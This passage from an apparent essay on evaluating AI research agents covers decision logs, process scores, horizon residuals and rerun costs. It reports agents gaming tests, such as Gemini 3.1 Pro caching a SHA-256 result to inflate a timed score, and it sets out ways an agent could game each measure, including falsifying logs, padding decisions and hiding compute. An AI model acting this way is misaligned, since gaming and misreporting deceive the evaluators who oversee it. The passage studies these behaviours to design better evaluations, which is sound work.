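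| Check on execution | The job's own records confirm that it skipped the intended batches |
| Failed runs | One crash from a wrong file path, after 4 minutes |
| Human intervention | An engineer replaced a faulty machine and gave no advice |
| Beliefs afterwards | Learning rate 60%, splitting code 40% |

The 65% is the 50% chance that the data are bad plus a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that they are fine but the restart makes the jump vanish anyway. If an evaluator thinks the agent chose badly, this entry helps them find out why. The agent might have had strange beliefs, or it might have had reasonable beliefs but misjudged the resources an experiment would take. If the job had skipped the wrong batches, the fault would have been in the execution rather than the choice.

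The protocol would have to log every failed run, even the uninformative ones, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a success came from one careful attempt or was the luckiest of 60. It would also have to describe human interventions as well as count them, because some contribute much more to the research than others. Replacing a faulty machine leaves the research to the agent, but a remark such as "have you looked at the learning rate?" could contribute more than all the agent's own reasoning.

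An agent could still choose a test first, then add two weak alternatives to the entry to make the choice look considered. The entry also can't include options the agent didn't think of, so an evaluator who wants to assess the agent's imagination would have to ask other researchers what they would have added.

### Feedback that changes the run

Keeping a log may also change what the agent does. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, tried on an agent that had to discover the laws of a simulated physical world. After each experiment, software showed the agent how badly its current theory fitted its data and which range of settings it had explored. The agent had to acknowledge both in a sentence before going on.

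One world contained three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent submitted the wrong law, and its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass. With the readings, it noticed that the misfit was far larger than the noise, asked whether the particles differed, and scored 1.0. This is a single pair of runs, and He and colleagues present it only as proof that the idea can work. When they put the same readings at the top of the prompt instead, the agent never mentioned them in an entire run. An evaluator should therefore require the same log from every agent, and also run each agent a few times without it to measure how much the log helps.

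The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to software to make it fail. Failures are rare, so the fuzzer also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and builds on inputs that reach new parts. Reaching new code is only a sign of progress, and a separate check establishes whether there is a bug. He and colleagues want research agents to have both an easily measured signal of progress, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation, and a final check against evidence the agent could not use during its search.

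They propose three controlled comparisons to find out whether this would help:

- Take a fixed pool of candidate findings and a fixed budget for validating them. Use the progress signal to choose which ones to validate, and count whether more of them hold up than with an uninformative signal.
- Give the same agent the same total budget under two conditions. In one, it chooses each experiment in the light of earlier results, and in the other it makes many separate attempts. Compare the number of confirmed discoveries per unit of cost.
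- Take one finished search and report its findings in two ways, first by trusting the score the agent was optimising and then by using protected evidence. Compare the rates of false discovery.

Each comparison changes one thing, so a failure would point to the signal, the search or the final check. Testing the final check takes the least work, because it needs no new search. In an analysis of MLE-bench cited by He and colleagues, agents picked their final submissions by validation score. Choosing the submissions with the best hidden-test scores would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is due to luck in the hidden test, so it overstates what the agents lost by selecting on validation scores.

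Even a progress signal that passes the first comparison might be a poor way to rank agents. Fuzzers that reach more code tend to find more bugs, but the fuzzer that reaches the most code does not always find the most bugs.

### What to measure afterwards

No single measure covers everything that can go wrong in a long run, and an agent or its developer could game any of them.

| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How to game it |
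|---|---|---|
| Held-out result | The solution works only on data the agent could see | Exploit a flaw in the test |
| Compute used | The agent succeeded by trying everything | Move the work to something nobody meters |
| Share of choices inside the acceptable set | A reckless choice happened to work | Log many trivial choices that nobody could fault |
| Accuracy of predictions | The agent doesn't understand its own experiments | Run experiments with obvious results |
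| Response to contrary evidence | The agent clings to a refuted idea, or drops an idea after one weak test | Design tests that a favourite idea can't fail |
| Repeated runs | One success was luck | Report only the best runs |
| Claims checked against logs | Numbers come from the wrong experiment, or failures are missing | Make claims too vague to check, or falsify the logs |

Agents already exploit flaws in tests. Of the 252 solutions that Li and colleagues checked for new approaches, 16 relied on shortcuts specific to the evaluation. In the experiment with lessons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.620 without making the calculation faster. A held-out score can't expose this if the hidden test has the same flaw, so somebody has to read the code of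 the winning solutions.

Logging trivial decisions can inflate an agent's share of acceptable choices. An agent that makes ten real decisions and gets four badly wrong has a share of 60%. If it also logs 40 trivial decisions, such as what to name a file, its share rises to 92%. The evaluator should therefore choose which decisions count, for instance all those that commit more than 5% of the budget, and weight each mistake by its expected loss.

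Predictions need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent in the sample log gave a probability of 65% and was wrong, so its penalty is 0.65², or 0.42. At 100%, the penalty would have been 1. If an agent's actual estimate is 65%, reporting 65% gives it the lowest expected penalty. But it could get almost no penalty by running only experiments whose results are obvious. To prevent this, the evaluator can have another model predict the result from the same log, and give the agent credit only for predicting better than that model. Obvious experiments would then earn no credit, because both would predict the results equally well.

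An agent's response to contrary evidence is harder to score, because changing course can be as wrong as persisting. Li and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried a strong algorithm once, found it slow and gave it up. A fresh copy of the model, given the current code but no memory of the attempt, implemented the algorithm correctly and overtook the original. In one of the physics runs, by contrast, the agent submitted a law that was 3.7 standard deviations from its own data. In both cases, the evaluator can use the log's entry on what would change the plan to check whether the test could have refuted the idea and whether the agent then did what it had said it would do.

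The setup provides most of the protection for the last two measures. The evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand and report them all, and the software should record commands, results and compute where the agent can't edit them. If the agent can edit the logs, checking its claims against them only compares one thing it wrote with another. Even an accurate log can't show that an experiment was worth running, so checking claims against logs can supplement the other measures but not replace them.

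### Process scores without a judge

The process scores of Li and colleagues need no judge, but their formulas leave room for gaming. The score for solution framing uses the agent's first 20 checkpoints, which are the versions it saves for scoring:

framing = (A + B + C) / 3

A, B and C are the averages of the best score so far over checkpoints 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20. An agent that stops early keeps its best score for the remaining checkpoints. Two agents that improve equally fast by different methods get the same framing score.

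The framing score counts checkpoints instead of hours, so an agent can raise its score by saving less often. Suppose an agent saves the starting version, which scores zero, and saves nothing more until it has a solution that scores 0.8. Its framing score is 0.75. Another agent saves ten versions that score zero and reaches 0.8 with the eleventh. Its framing score is 0.27, even if it took less time. Li and colleagues told the agents to save every iteration, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 2.5 scored rounds per run, while GPT-5.5 averaged 10.1. Their identical framing scores may therefore not mean that they were equally good at finding a direction.

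The feedback-control score is higher when an agent ends with its best version and recovers quickly from setbacks. If an agent's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, then climbs to 0.5 and back to 0.6, it gets 1 for keeping its best result and 0.5 for taking two checkpoints to recover, or 0.75 overall. An agent that never has a setback and ends with its best version gets 1. Small, safe changes therefore score better than a risk followed by a recovery. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback score of the seven models, mostly because it had few setbacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise evaluators to read the scores alongside the number of rounds and setbacks.

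These scores are cheap to calculate and anyone can check them, but only on tasks where a program can score every version.

### What a long project adds

An agent may choose well in a short test and badly on the fifth day of a project. The project's success rate alone won't show whether the agent's choices got worse, because a longer project also gives it more chances to fail. An agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs will complete all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even though it is as likely to succeed at the last repair as at the first.

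Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring what remains after this effect. The evaluator tests the agent on each stage separately, predicts its success on the whole task and compares the prediction with what happens:

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

If the agent completes all four repairs 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean that its performance on short stages fully accounts for the result. A negative residual would mean that it succeeds more often than predicted, perhaps because it can recover from early mistakes.

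The ChainSWE benchmark gives a reason to expect positive residuals in programming. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. A research agent has a similar problem if an early wrong conclusion shapes its later experiments.

Peng and colleagues set out a procedure in eight steps. The evaluator first declares the stages and rules, defines the state from which each stage starts, and matches the budgets. The evaluator then measures each stage separately and chooses a model to combine the measurements. Before running the whole task, the evaluator predicts its result. The evaluator then looks for causes by changing one thing at a time, such as clearing the agent's history. The last two steps are to repeat the calculation with other reasonable ways of dividing the task, and to audit the benchmark for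 leaks and biased task selection.

Estimating the residual precisely takes many runs. Even if the evaluator ran each of the four stages 20 times and the whole task 50 times, the 95% interval for the residual of 1.41 would extend from about 0.5 to 2.4. The agent could be succeeding anywhere from about a tenth to three fifths as often as predicted.

Peng and colleagues designed the procedure for coding tasks and have not yet applied it to a benchmark. Research is harder to divide into stages than coding. In the example of the failed training run, one agent might test the data first and another the code. They would then reach the second decision knowing different things, so the evaluator could not start both from the same checkpoint. A simpler version might still be useful, in which the evaluator gives a fresh copy of the agent the log and files from day five and sees whether it chooses better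 than the agent that has been working all week.

### The cost of judging one decision

An evaluator who doesn't trust experts or process scores could rerun both branches of a decision fork many times. The number of runs depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect:

runs per branch = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the branches, measured in standard deviations of the final score. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If repeated runs of the bird-identification project typically vary by two percentage points, half a standard deviation is one point, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 63 runs per branch.

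The table assumes that each run uses 40 GPU-hours after the fork, as in a full TasteVal run, and that a GPU-hour costs $2.50.

| Difference between branches | Runs per branch | GPU-hours for both branches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 1,280 | $3,200 |
| ½ standard deviation | 63 | 5,040 | $12,600 |
| ¼ standard deviation | 252 | 20,160 | $50,400 |

Halving the difference between two options quadruples the cost of detecting it, so the closest decisions are the most expensive to judge, although they usually matter least. The agent's tokens cost extra. Claude Opus 5.5's runs in TasteVal cost $282 each including GPU time, so 126 runs at that rate would cost about $35,500. A fork late in a project costs less because there is less work left to repeat.

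Even this would not show whether the decision was reasonable. Reruns average out luck in training and in the agent's later choices, but a fact the agent did not know stays the same in every rerun. Suppose a bug caused the jump in the loss, and the team keeps testing until one test comes back positive. Testing the code first finds the bug after 24 hours in every rerun, while testing the data, then the learning rate, then the code takes 33 hours. Testing the code first would therefore be faster in all 63 pairs of runs, even though starting with the data was much quicker on average given what the team knew.

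The evaluator also has to vary the unknown fact to average over it. One way is to plant faults in a set of small training runs, giving half of them bad data, 30% a high learning rate and 20% a bug, without telling the agent which run has which fault. A good first test then saves time on average across the set. This takes far less compute than rerunning a large project, but the evaluator has to choose the proportions, and the agent can find only the kinds of fault that the evaluator thought to plant.

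An evaluator could instead use the same 5,040 GPU-hours to run each branch once at 63 different forks. This would give almost no information about any one decision, but it would estimate the average gain from the agent's choices over the alternatives. The estimate would be about as precise as before if the gain is similar at every fork, and less precise if it varies a lot. For comparing agents, this average is more useful than a verdict on one choice.

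The evaluator can also stop each branch early. Li and colleagues did this to measure how much an agent's memory helps. Near the middle of a run, they let the agent continue with its memory, gave the same code to a fresh copy without it, and compared only the next version each produced. Memory helped six of the seven models, by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a single step takes two GPU-hours instead of 40, judging a decision with 63 runs per branch would cost $630. But a comparison that ends after one step favours quick gains, as the framing score does.

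Asking experts first is probably the best use of a limited budget. If a small panel agrees on whether a choice was reasonable, there is little need for reruns, and the evaluator can save them for decisions that divide the panel and commit a large part of the budget. Experts can all be wrong together, so it would also be worth rerunning a few randomly chosen decisions on which they agree.

### How much of the research Claude leads

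Anthropic has tried to measure, more broadly, how much of a laboratory's research AI already leads. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company published the figure in September 2026, along with other measures of the pace of AI development.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its internal work. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, extracted about 15,000 tasks and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI took part. Separate Claude evaluators then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction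 and people only supervise.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at least collaborative. Nearly two thirds was therefore collaborative but not led by Claude, and a slightly more generous rater could raise the 26% considerably by counting some of that work as led by Claude. Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, so they may share a view of what counts as leading. If the method stayed the same, any resulting bias would distort the rise since February less, because it would affect both figures. People who had done the work could rate a random sample of it to measure the bias.

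The figure measures delegation, not the quality of Claude's decisions. A company could raise it by letting agents run unnecessary experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that depend less on a rater's opinion, such as how researchers spend their time, capital's share of research spending, and the number of incidents in which an AI subverts its overseers. An auditor could check some of these against a company's accounts. These measures don't assess the quality of decisions either, but they would show where poor decisions could do the most damage.

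A decision log also needs fields that software can check, as Anthropic's monitoring figures illustrate. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged.

### The case against standardising early

A standard could be out of date before evaluators agree on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. A protocol can outlast its tasks, but parts of it will also become outdated. Rules about how often an agent must consult a person, for example, would mean little for an agent that works alone for weeks.

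Developers can also train agents to meet a standard. If a well-known score rewards choices that a panel would defend, agents may learn to choose experiments that are easy to defend and stop suggesting ones that experts would not have thought of. An official list of acceptable experiments would make this worse, because it would reward agents for following the habits of current researchers.

Evaluators also do not yet know which details of a protocol matter. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable ways of setting the checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs on the same tasks. They would then report no firm conclusion, whereas a standard that allowed only one way would hide the disagreement and make the result look firm. They say their proposal would be much weaker if such reversals were common.

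Expense is another objection. The full evaluation by Li and colleagues cost about $100,000 in model use, even though each model had only three attempts at each task in the main comparison. If a standard required many more repetitions, few universities could afford to follow it, and the companies that sell the agents would do most of the testing.

These are good reasons not to settle on one score, pass mark or set of tasks, but weaker reasons to delay agreeing on what to record. An evaluator with a complete log can apply new measures to old runs, but nobody can reconstruct the options an agent considered if it never wrote them down. Two evaluators who disagree about the acceptable set can also mark the same log and find the decisions on which they differ. A common format for recording decisions, budgets, failed runs and human interventions could therefore come first, while evaluators continue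 to compete over scoring. Published logs would reveal the tasks to future models, so evaluators who keep their tasks secret would have to show the logs to an independent auditor instead.
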